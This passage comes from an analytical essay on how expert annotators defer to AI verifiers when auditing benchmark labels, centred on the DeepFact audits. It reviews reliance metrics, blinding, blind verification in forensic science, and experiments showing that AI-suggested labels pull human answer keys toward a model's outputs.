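| RSR | 19/23 | 83% | 0% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 80% ÷ 17.4% | 4.6 | 1 |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that eight used the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. They point out that neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the AI. RAIR doesn't show this by itself either, and has to be reported with RSR, because someone who always defers to the AI gets a perfect RAIR. The ratio combines the two in one number but doesn't show how much advice people took. Someone who accepts 10% of correct challenges and 1% of wrong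 ones has a ratio of 10, more than twice the DeepFact experts' figure, despite rejecting 90% of the correct challenges.

Two experiments with explanations show how a combined figure can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, because people became more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

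The measured rate of over-reliance also depends heavily on how one treats shared errors, where the expert's first answer and the AI's verdict are wrong in the same way. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take what they call the traditional view, which counts accepting the AI's wrong answer as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. On that definition, the DeepFact experts over-relied in 20 of the 39 cases where the AI was wrong (51%), although in 16 of those 20 they had made the mistake before seeing its verdict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree, which is why Schemmer's measures leave those cases out. In an audit, the experts also never ruled on these cases, which is another reason to leave them out. Shared errors still affect the quality of the answer key, so a benchmark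 should report them separately.

All these measures are based only on the answers, not the reasons for them. Raees and Papangelis mention an extension by Morrison and colleagues that covers cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong. Such cases matter more in audit-then-score than in most advice studies, because the AI's rationale enters the benchmark along with its verdict. An expert who accepts a right verdict for a wrong reason adds to RAIR and leaves a faulty rationale in the benchmark.

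### A rule that gives the same counts without any checking

The counts rule out complete deference, but they do not show that the experts checked anything, because 120 of the 143 items were planted errors. An expert who always answered "unsupported" would get five more items right than the experts did after round 1.

A milder version of this habit fits the eight-way table remarkably well. Suppose an expert follows the rule that "unsupported" wins every dispute. If the AI objects to a sentence the expert had passed, the expert gives way. If the AI defends a sentence the expert had rejected, the expert stands firm. On a planted error this rule always gives the right answer, and on a true sentence it always gives the wrong one. If planted errors make up the same 84% of the disputes as of the whole set, the rule predicts these counts:

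| Outcome | Observed | Predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adoptions | 32 | 33.6 |
| Refused corrections | 8 | 6.4 |
| Correct labels kept | 19 | 19.3 |
| Wrong adoptions | 4 | 3.7 |

An expert who followed the rule without opening any sources would have a sensitivity of about 2.0, slightly better than that of the real experts. This does not prove that anyone behaved this way, and the true share of planted errors among the disputes is unpublished. But the same table can result from either careful checking or mere suspicion.

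The ordinary claims give some reason to doubt the rule. It would have left every disputed claim unsupported, and the experts had to work on 361 claims in round 1. The final key has only about 255 unsupported claims, including the planted ones. Either the experts didn't follow the rule on ordinary claims, or the later rounds reversed many of the results. (Some of the 361 may have been disputes between "inconclusive" and "contradictory", which would weaken this argument.)

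Separate accuracy figures for supported and unsupported items would settle the matter. The same 115 right labels could come from very different experts:

| | Planted errors caught | True sentences passed | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful expert | 95 of 120 (79%) | 20 of 23 (87%) | 83% |
| A suspicious expert | 113 of 120 (94%) | 2 of 23 (9%) | 51% |

Both these invented experts have an overall accuracy of 80.4%. Signal detection separates them if we treat an unsupported sentence as the signal, as *Measuring the Human Contribution* does. H is then the share of errors the expert catches, and F is the share of true sentences the expert wrongly rejects. The careful expert has a sensitivity of 1.9, and the suspicious expert has a sensitivity of 0.2.

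The mix of items also changes how suspicious an expert ought to be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best threshold. If all mistakes are equally costly, an expert should call a sentence unsupported when the evidence is at least β times as likely for an unsupported sentence as for a supported one, where

β = (share of true sentences) ÷ (share of unsupported sentences).

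On the known-answer items, β is 23/120, or 0.19. Without the planted errors, 27% of the test claims are unsupported, so β is 73/27, or 2.7. The best threshold for the hidden test is thus about 14 times lower than for real claims, which means the test rewards more suspicion. Experts can't tell which items are hidden and have to treat them all alike, so a group that became too suspicious of real claims would score better on the test.

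Even with separate figures, 23 true sentences are too few for a precise answer. If experts passed 19 of them, the 95% interval would run from 63% to 93%. Narrowing it to about ten points either side would take roughly 60 true sentences.

### Rounds 2 and 3

Huang and colleagues give no eight-way table for the later rounds, where deference is harder to detect. The verifiers in rounds 2 and 3 matched the final labels of the whole test set 83.4% and 87.2% of the time. The experts were right on about 85% and 91% of the known-answer items. These figures cover different items and can't be compared exactly, but they are close enough that complete deference might have produced similar results.

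Final accuracy can fail to show whether an expert deferred to the verifier, as an invented example illustrates. Round 2 began with 115 right labels and 28 wrong ones. Suppose the new verifier correctly disputed 15 of the wrong labels and mistakenly disputed 8 of the right ones. An expert who accepted every challenge would finish with 115 + 15 − 8 = 122 right labels. An expert who checked each challenge, and accepted 9 of the correct ones and 2 of the mistaken ones, would also finish with 115 + 9 − 2 = 122. Only their acceptance rates distinguish them, since the first expert accepted all 23 challenges and the second accepted 11.

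The gain in round 2 was smaller than round 1 would lead one to expect. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser:

accuracy = p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)·a·H

Here p is the accuracy of the existing labels, a is the AI's accuracy, and H and F are the acceptance rates as before. The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. For round 1 it gives 80.7%, almost exactly the observed figure. For round 2, with p at 80.4%, a at 83.4% and the same acceptance rates, it gives about 91%, but the experts reached only 85% or 86%.

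The most likely reason is that the mistakes were no longer unrelated. Of the 28 labels still wrong after round 1, 20 matched a wrong verdict from a verifier running on GPT-4.1, and the round 2 verifier also ran on GPT-4.1. For the other eight, the experts had already rejected the correction once. But the experts would also have fallen short if they had begun to accept more wrong challenges, and nothing published for round 2 shows which explanation is correct.

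The round 3 results suggest that the experts did not defer completely to the GPT-5 verifier. If they had accepted every challenge, the final labels would have matched its verdicts on every claim, but the two differ on 12.8% of the test claims, or about 79 of 621. Assuming that this score uses the same verdicts that the experts audited, they rejected the verifier's challenge in at least 79 of the 182 disputes they worked on in that round, though this doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones.

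The number of disputes fell from round to round, perhaps because the labels were improving, or perhaps because they were moving closer to the verifiers' verdicts. The verifiers all ran on OpenAI models, so once an expert accepts a verdict from one, the next is likely to find the same papers and agree, even if the verdict is wrong.

Accuracy on the known-answer items rose as the disputes fell, which suggests that some of the decline was real improvement. Running the verifier on another company's model offers a further check. DeepFact-Eval matched the final labels on 81.5% of claims with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.4% with GPT-4.1. The gap of about 12 claims is small, which is mildly reassuring, but if the Gemini version was actually more accurate, even a small deficit would be a sign of drift. Comparing both versions on the known-answer items, where the answers don't depend on any verifier,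 would help show which is more accurate.

### Relabelling a month later

When the experts relabelled the ordinary claims, 92.7% of their labels stayed the same, so about 35 changed if they relabelled all 478. High consistency often indicates careful work, since an expert whose mistakes were random would need to be about 96% accurate to repeat their own answers this often.

However, many mistakes are systematic. An expert who missed a detail by reading only a paper's abstract may read only the abstract again and miss the detail again. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless one knows why the mistakes occur.

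It is even weaker evidence about deference, because the experts could still see the AI's verdicts. An expert who deferred completely to the last verifier both times would be 100% consistent. A month is long enough to forget many claims, but experts who had forgotten them could still repeat their earlier labels by following the verdicts they were shown.

Huang's team had seen a similar effect between people in its pilot study. Second annotators working even slightly outside their own topic often deferred to the first, which could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. For the later relabelling, the most informative figure would be how often experts who had switched to the AI's verdict on a claim chose the same label again with the verdicts hidden. Experts who had understood the evidence should mostly do so, while those who had deferred would tend to return to the original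 answer.

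## What annotators are kept from knowing about the AI

Blinding means withholding information that could sway annotators, such as an AI verifier's accuracy or its verdicts. DeepFact hid the verifiers' accuracy from its experts, so they could not follow a verifier because of its reputation for accuracy. But it showed them the verdicts, so they could still defer in several ways, including by copying what they saw.

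### What the DeepFact experts knew

In each audit, Huang and colleagues told the experts that both the AI's verdicts and the experts' own labels contained errors, and to use their own judgement in accepting, rejecting or revising a verdict. The annotation screen showed the AI's verdict and rationale, with boxes for the expert's verdict and a short justification.

The instruction was true and probably discouraged blind acceptance, but it left out how often the AI was right in disputes. In round 1, the AI was right in 40 of the 63 disputes over known-answer items, so an expert who took "both contain errors" to mean "equally reliable" would have trusted it somewhat too little.

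The experts could still work out a good deal about the AI. In round 1 they had written one of the two rationales, so they knew that the other was the AI's. They also saw enough claims to judge its quality, an average of about 72 each in that round and 158 over all three, assuming five experts. An expert who opens the sources learns who was right in most disputes and can fairly estimate the AI's accuracy. If an expert accepts proposals without checking, however, each acceptance looks like another case in which the AI was right, so the resulting impression is circular. Hiding the AI's accuracy therefore does least to prevent deference among the experts most inclined to defer.

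The validation claims, which the team labelled itself, probably lacked even this protection, because its members presumably knew which verifiers were stronger.

Organisers can hide four things, and each closes a different route to deference:

| What the organisers hide | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | In the DeepFact audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy | Following the AI on its reputation | Judging its record from experience, or assuming that it is good | Hidden |
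| The fact that an AI wrote the rationale | Favouring or distrusting a text because of its author | Guessing the author from the style, or finding the text persuasive | Visible |
| The verdict, until the annotator has answered | Basing the first answer on the AI's | Switching once the verdict appears | Hidden in round 0 only |
| The order in which the verifiers improve | Trusting a verifier more because it comes later | Noticing that the challenges are getting better | Quality hidden, but always weakest to strongest |

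### Telling people how accurate a model is

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a stated accuracy figure changes how people use a model's advice. They asked 1,994 people recruited online to predict, for 40 speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the researchers gave some participants no accuracy figure and told others that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate.

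The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its answer, even though the advice was the same. Hiding the accuracy removes this effect. But halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far, and the stated accuracy mattered less after that. In a second experiment, it still had an effect after people saw the model get everything right, but little or none after they saw it get only 55% right. In a third, the accuracy people observed affected their trust whatever the stated accuracy was. People seemed to compare the model's record with their own and to trust it more if it had done better. DeepFact's experts could make the same comparison, though less precisely, since the audits gave them no running score.

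Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also studied the confidence score that a model attaches to each prediction. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises this line of research as showing that confidence scores had little effect on trust, while stated and observed accuracy had more. Hiding a verifier's track record may therefore matter more than removing phrases such as "with high confidence" from its rationales, although a written argument can convey confidence in ways a number cannot.

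People who know nothing about an AI's accuracy may still be inclined to trust it. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. Depending on the group, its advice was accurate always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned which kind they were dealing with. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

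DeepFact's experts could look things up, which these participants were told not to do, but an expert who never opens a source gets no feedback either.

Hiding the AI's accuracy from annotators does very little harm to the answer key. Knowing how often the AI's challenges are right could help experts decide how readily to accept them, but in round 1 even the best threshold for accepting them would have prevented only about one error.

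The order in which verifiers are used can also reveal their relative accuracy. Annotators who knew that DeepFact's verifiers got stronger each round would have had reason to defer most in round 3, which settled the released labels. Hiding this from them helps only partly, because people expect newer systems to be better. The number of claims needing work also fell each round, which an expert could easily take as a sign that the verifier had improved.

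A team could instead give each expert the verifiers in a different order, or mix the disputes from all three in one unlabelled batch. By varying the order, the team could also tell whether experts accepted more challenges because the verifiers had improved or because the experts had come to trust them.

### Naming the source of a rationale

Knowing that a machine wrote advice can make people trust it more or less, depending on the task. Yin and colleagues review several earlier experiments on this. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms human forecasters. Yeomans and colleagues found that people distrust software that predicts which jokes others will find funny, even though it outperforms human recommenders. But when Logg and colleagues asked people to predict song popularity or romantic matches, they relied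 on advice more when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's answer and their own, as DeepFact's experts did in round 1.

Jones and colleagues found that people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The AI and the humans also wrote different messages, so the gap may not come from the name alone. To measure the effect of the name, researchers would have to show people the same rationale under both names.

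In an ordinary audit, organisers cannot hide the AI's authorship from the expert who wrote the other rationale. But they could ask someone new to the claim to compare two unsigned rationales, as the DeepFact team did when it checked its verifier on SciFact, an older dataset.

### Stricter blinding on SciFact and ExpertQA

SciFact is a set of scientific claims, each labelled according to the abstract of a research paper, with sentences from the abstract given as justification. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of the 188 labels that Huang and colleagues tested. In 12 of these cases, they found that the sentences given did not establish the label. For example, SciFact labelled as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its figures suggested a higher risk from a rare one.

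For the other 17 disagreements, experts compared two packages, each with a rationale and an abstract, without knowing which came from SciFact and which from the AI. They were not confident enough to settle 7 of these disagreements. In the remaining 10, they preferred the AI's package 4 times and SciFact's 6 times.

The experts were not told which package was the AI's, so that they could not favour it. They may have guessed, though, because SciFact's rationales are sentences copied from abstracts, while DeepFact-Eval writes its own explanations. Rewriting both in the same form would have made guessing harder.

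Huang's team then applied the rate of 4 in 10 to all 17 disagreements and counted the 12 poorly supported labels in the AI's favour. This raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7%. Ten decisions are too few to support this estimate, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. A poorly supported label may also be correct. Crediting the AI only with the four cases that blinded experts decided in its favour gives an accuracy of 163 out of 188, or 86.7%.

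ExpertQA contains language models' answers to questions written by experts, with a factuality label for each sentence. The team sampled 100 sentences labelled "definitely correct" and 100 labelled "definitely incorrect", and DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of these labels. The team set aside 14 of the disputed sentences, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down a question, because they contained no factual claim. It then gave 30 of the other 76 to experts who saw neither the recorded label nor the AI's verdict. The experts agreed with the AI in 28 cases, or 93% (95% interval 79% to 98%).

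The experts could not defer to a verdict they had not seen, but they were free to use language-model tools. The verifier, DeepFact-Eval, also runs on a language model, and different models often make the same mistakes, so an expert who copied a chatbot's answer could agree with the verifier without checking anything.

If most of the disagreements were over sentences that ExpertQA had marked as incorrect and DeepFact-Eval had marked as correct, experts who tend to pass claims would often have agreed with DeepFact-Eval anyway. Separate results for sentences that ExpertQA had marked as correct and as incorrect would show whether this happened.

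On both datasets, the experts re-examined only the labels that the AI disputed. This check can raise the AI's score but never lower it, because the experts don't see the claims where the AI and the label make the same mistake. Adding some undisputed claims to the batch would give the experts a chance to find these mistakes.

### Hiding AI labels from human checkers

Other benchmark makers have used AI to produce labels and people to check them. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether AI agents' actions comply with written policies. A language model proposed each label, and a human reviewer who could see the proposed label checked it. The team discarded cases that failed the review. A reviewer who sees the proposed label can approve it without much thought, just as an auditor can in audit-then-score.

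The team then sampled 100 of the finished test cases for a second review, with the labels and all model judgements hidden. The reviewer agreed with 98 of the labels. If the open review had let many wrong labels through, the blinded one should have produced more disagreements, so this is good evidence about the cases that remained. It is not evidence about the doubtful cases the team had already discarded. Shang and colleagues caution that the figure measures agreement with one reviewer and does not estimate the labels' accuracy.

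*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether language models act on what they know about their own limits, and software does most of the scoring. One author labelled 420 items with the automated scores hidden to prevent anchoring, and agreed with the software on about 90% of them.

Wang reconciled the disagreements in a separate pass, and attributes 40 of them to the software's failure to extract a model's answer from its response and only one to a labelling error. The reported error rate of 0.24% thus depends on this second pass, when Wang could see both answers. Wang's first judgements were blind, but the decision about which disagreements counted as errors was not. A different person could have made that decision without knowing which answer was the software's. Wang also had five people label 600 items blind, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them.

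In *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors served as annotators and saw neither the AI's labels nor each other's. The benchmark covers factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.5 read scientists' reasons for judging 178 review comments incorrect and decided whether each comment misstated the paper or merely showed poor judgement. The two annotators made the same decisions afterwards.

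The reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 between the two annotators, and 0.76 and 0.77 between each of them and GPT-5.5. The annotators could not have reached these figures by copying the AI. But they and the AI read the same reasons, and under the guidelines, the annotators were to open the paper only when the reasons were not enough to decide. If a scientist's reasons misdescribed the paper, all three could have repeated the mistake.

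Song and colleagues also reran their main comparison with the annotators' labels in place of GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 was one of the systems under test and its labels might have favoured it. The difference between the two systems ranged from −3.7 to +2.7 points depending on whose labels they used, and was never significant.

### Blind verification in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have faced the same problem with human checkers. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Other examiners confirmed the match, but they already knew the first examiner's conclusion. Spanish police later matched the print to another man. The FBI then introduced blind verification for some comparisons, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded.

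Asking experts to use their own judgement is no substitute for withholding information from them. In a 2006 experiment, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They said it was the pair wrongly matched by the FBI in the Mayfield case, but told the examiners to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three examiners decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original conclusion. The sample was small, but all five examiners were experienced, and four changed their conclusions despite the instruction.

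Blind verification fails if the choice of cases reveals the first examiner's conclusion. An examiner who receives only matches to verify knows that the first examiner found a match, so the laboratory has to include some non-matches. Similarly, if an audit uses two possible labels and experts reconsider only disputed claims, they can infer that the AI chose the label they didn't, even if the screen hides its verdict. This is another reason to include undisputed claims in the batch.

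Examiners sometimes need information that could bias them. A DNA analyst, for example, must eventually compare the suspect's profile with the sample from the crime scene. In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, in which the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions let the analyst revise the first interpretation within limits, as long as the revision is documented.

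An audit could follow a similar sequence:

1. The expert labels the claim unaided, and records a confidence level and the sources consulted.
2. The expert sees the sources that the AI found, without its verdict or rationale, and may revise the label.
3. The expert sees the verdict and rationale, and may revise the label again, giving a reason.

An expert who changes a label at the second step can't be deferring to the AI's verdict itself, because experts don't see it until the third step, although the AI's choice of sources may hint at it. DeepFact's experts skipped the second step and received the AI's evidence and answer together.

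### What hiding the verdict costs

Withholding the verdict altogether would also remove some of the help that makes people more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed an AI's advice in stages on a difficult task. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, yet their accuracy stayed far below that, so people do not always defer to an AI even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

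The DeepFact experts might still have made some of their gain in round 1 if they had seen only the AI's sources. An expert who overlooked a swapped citation may need only the right paper, but one who misread a table may need someone to point out the correct row.

An easier safeguard, which DeepFact used, is to have annotators answer before they see the AI's answer. Counting correct and wrong adoptions requires the experts' unaided labels. Answering first also lets annotators record their doubts before the AI can dispel them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Rewarding accuracy brought some of them back, but people still gave far fewer than they did without AI. DeepFact's experts recorded their uncertainty before seeing the AI's answer, through confidence ratings in round 0.

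Having annotators answer before they see the AI's verdict protects them less once the verdict appears. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment also answered first, yet when they received no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them about half the time. Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it, which would lead them to adopt fewer of the AI's errors but reject more of its valid corrections.

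Organisers could also run the audit openly, then ask different experts to label a random sample blind, including some claims whose labels the audit changed. At 25 minutes per claim, the upper estimate for DeepFact's unaided round, 100 claims would take about 42 hours and cost about $1,250. But unaided experts are often wrong, so many disagreements with the audited labels would be the new experts' mistakes. The new experts would probably need to see the AI's sources, though not its verdict, to provide a useful check.

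## Experiments on whether people follow AI-suggested labels

DeepFact had no comparison group of experts who reconsidered their labels without AI output, so the study cannot show how much the AI's verdicts influenced them. An experiment can measure this by randomly choosing which annotators see an AI's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Groups who saw the suggestions chose the suggested labels about twice as often as those who didn't. But these annotators were crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, and they were interpreting conversations, where there is often no single right answer. Studies of emissions figures, search results and mammograms each come closer to auditing in some respect.

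### Labelling conversations

The main experiment used 200 quotes from small-group discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written 20 labels for such quotes, including "Employers", which applies when a speaker mentions their workplace as a factor in a health decision. Five annotators read each quote and picked any labels that applied. A label counted as the crowd's answer if at least three of them picked it.

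Each annotator worked under one of four conditions. A control group saw only the quote. A second group also saw a list of labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 under the heading "Suggested tags:". A third group saw the list under the heading "Suggested tags from AI:". The fourth group saw the same suggestions already highlighted among the answer options.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose, by how many annotators had to agree. Each range covers results from the three ways of showing suggestions.

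| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

A majority vote can magnify an influence that all the annotators share, so the first row may overstate how much individuals changed. The three rows together imply that the average annotator chose between 65% and 78% of the suggested labels after seeing them, and between 30% and 54% without seeing them. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had less influence, and the crowd chose 65% of them by majority.

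Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The second and third groups saw identical lists under headings that differed by two words. Both groups rated the suggestions about equally helpful, and the crowd adopted more than 80% of them in each case. This is a cleaner test of disclosure than comparing different messages from people and machines, although many annotators in the second group may have guessed that the suggestions came from a machine.

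Annotators took longer with suggestions. They spent 54 seconds per quote without them, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 seconds with a written list. Part of the increase may be because annotators with suggestions also had to rate them. Those annotators also felt that they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions with well-established answers to check whether annotators had stopped thinking. Annotators failed 11.6% of these questions, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions. But the questions were easy, because they used quotes on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. Someone could pass them and still follow the AI on ambiguous quotes.

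### The effect on the model's score

The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude from the labels. Unaided crowds found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motive. Crowds given a written list of suggestions found 19, which made it tied for second most common.

The AI suggestions also changed how good the models looked. The team scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels in the answer key or adds labels that are not in it. With the unaided crowd's labels as the key, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44. With labels from crowds who had seen the model's own suggestions as the key, each model averaged 0.79 for the same answers.

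The increase varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education by community organisations but stayed at 0.81 on hopes for life after the pandemic. A weak match with the unaided crowd left more room for the score to rise, but it may also mean that GPT-4 understood the label differently and that annotators then adopted its interpretation.

Schroeder and colleagues call the increase inflation. That is fair if the unaided labels are the better standard, but they may not be. Crowdworkers agreed only weakly to moderately on many labels, and the published codebook gives the same example, about a church that helped with childcare, for two quite different labels. GPT-4's suggestions may have shown some annotators what a label meant. The experiment shows that the suggestions moved the answer key toward the model's labels, but without known answers we can't tell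 how many of the changes were mistakes.

### Subjective labels and checkable claims

Annotators can usually check a claim in a research report against a source. If the report gives the wrong figure for water use, they can find the right one in the cited trial, however plausible the AI's rationale sounds. The source gives them grounds to reject a wrong suggestion, and it lets organisers check whether the suggestions that annotators accepted were correct. Someone deciding whether a speaker sounds hopeful has no comparable document, and may reasonably treat the AI's suggestion as another reader's opinion.

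Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation in *The Consensus Trap*. They argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in experience, such as how safe a street feels to women and to men. They describe a shift from people producing labels to people auditing machine labels, and warn that annotators are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. In subjective work, such as deciding what counts as a threat, suggestions that make everyone agree can remove information from the dataset even if no label is wrong. This concern doesn't apply to factual questions, such as whether a trial reported 12% or 40%, as long as annotators agree on the correct figure.

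People may therefore defer less on factual claims, but these claims also take longer to check, so accepting the AI's answer saves more work, which encourages deference. Unaided crowdworkers spent under a minute on a quote, whereas DeepFact's experts may have needed as much as 25 minutes for a claim. The effect in an audit of factual claims could therefore be larger or smaller than the doubling in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

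### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues ran an experiment using figures that experts had already established. Its 2,784 participants, also crowdworkers, each looked at ten tables from company reports. Each table appeared beside a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions for a given year, "according to the AI", and participants marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

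The first three tables were used to give participants an impression of the AI, and only the other seven counted toward the results. The AI's suggestions were wrong for four of those seven. Participants handled between 66% and 68% of the seven correctly, not far above the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion.

How often participants caught an error depended on its type:

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share caught |
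|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

If the four kinds of error were equally common (counting wrong year and wrong category separately), participants missed about a third of the errors. The wrong-year errors are the most informative about deference, because anyone who looked at the column headings could find the correct number in the same table. The errors that broke the rules are harder to interpret, because participants who missed them may have checked carefully but misunderstood the rules.

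Another table confirms that lack of knowledge caused many mistakes. The AI's suggestion for BlackBerry was correct, but participants had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see this, and only 21% accepted it. Deference cannot explain why the rest overruled it. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so there is no way to tell how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

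Time was a poor guide to quality, as participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on items they got right and on items they got wrong. Slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other differences, but they also made more needless corrections. Participants sped up as they worked, from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the rest. A similar drop in the time spent on DeepFact's audits is therefore weak evidence that experts had stopped checking.

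### Early impressions, pay and the effort of correcting

Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task at random. One was the accuracy of the first three suggestions, which were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the next seven suggestions. They received no feedback, so a bad start could make them wary only if they noticed the errors. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, participants who got no feedback also failed to learn how reliable their assistant was.

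The researchers also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. This had no meaningful effect on accuracy, missed errors or needless corrections. The bonus was small, most people could not win it, and many may already have been doing their best. DeepFact's experts had more at stake, because their full pay depended on passing the hidden tests, so the null result doesn't rule out an effect there. But it is a reason not to rely on pay to prevent deference.

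In the remaining variation, half the participants had to enter the right value when they marked a suggestion as incorrect, and the other half could move on. Those who had to enter a value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's errors but also made fewer needless corrections, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared with controls for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

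In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly made people less willing to object and barely changed how well they told right suggestions from wrong ones. Some needless objections may have disappeared because participants looked for the correct value and found that the AI had given it. A benchmark maker who drops the requirement should therefore expect to catch more errors but also to introduce some.

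Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects, so that nobody in the first group would save effort by agreeing. This suits tasks where a correction means finding a number or rewriting a passage. If the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", rejecting one gives the other, and the extra work is explaining the decision.

In audit-then-score, that extra work falls instead on experts who accept the AI's challenge. They have to change the label and, from the second round of DeepFact's audits, write a rationale, while experts who reject the challenge leave the benchmark as it is. If experts respond to effort as the crowdworkers did, this should make them adopt fewer of the AI's verdicts, including correct ones. It may have contributed to the disappointing gain in round 2. A fairer design would ask for the same thing after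 either decision, such as the source passage that settled the matter. Neither choice would then save work, and experts would have to open the source in both cases.

### Choosing reviewers

A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues surveyed people about their attitudes to AI and automation. Among the 1,230 who completed both, those with less favourable views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, though they also made more needless corrections. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, and the pattern held when the researchers controlled for those and for time spent.

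Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in some other way, such as care with tables or knowledge of how AI systems fail. The mix of suggestions also favoured sceptics, because more than half of the scored ones were wrong. For example, a hypothetical sceptic might catch 75% of wrong suggestions and needlessly change 35% of right ones, while a trusting reviewer catches 60% and needlessly changes 25%. With the study's mix of suggestions, the sceptic would score 71% and the trusting reviewer 66%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the sceptic would score 66% and the trusting reviewer 73.5%.

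These two hypothetical reviewers do equally well when 40% of suggestions are wrong. In DeepFact's first audit, the AI was wrong in 37% of the disputes over known-answer items, so a team of sceptics would have had no clear advantage. With a more accurate verifier, such a team might do harm.

Beck and colleagues recommend measuring labellers' attitudes toward AI in advance and choosing a group with varied views. They also note that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may miss errors when they check AI systems themselves. DeepFact's validation set relied on AI researchers in this way. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants who had not taken the attitude survey behaved much like the more AI-friendly participants who had, so ordinary crowdworkers may also lean toward trust.

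### What survey offices learned about checking

People also accept existing answers when no AI is involved. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that workers checking codes assigned by others missed at least half of the errors. In the same research, workers sent out to check an existing address list, which survey offices use to draw samples of households, added only 81% of the housing units missing from it.

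They were better at spotting the missing housing than wrong codes, perhaps because a building is visible, while recognising a wrong code takes judgement. In the Swedish census checks of 1965, checkers similarly missed a larger share of the errors in industry codes than of those in a simple household variable. Participants in the emissions experiment also did worst on errors that called for interpretation. These studies are decades apart and used very different tasks, so their agreement makes the pattern more credible.

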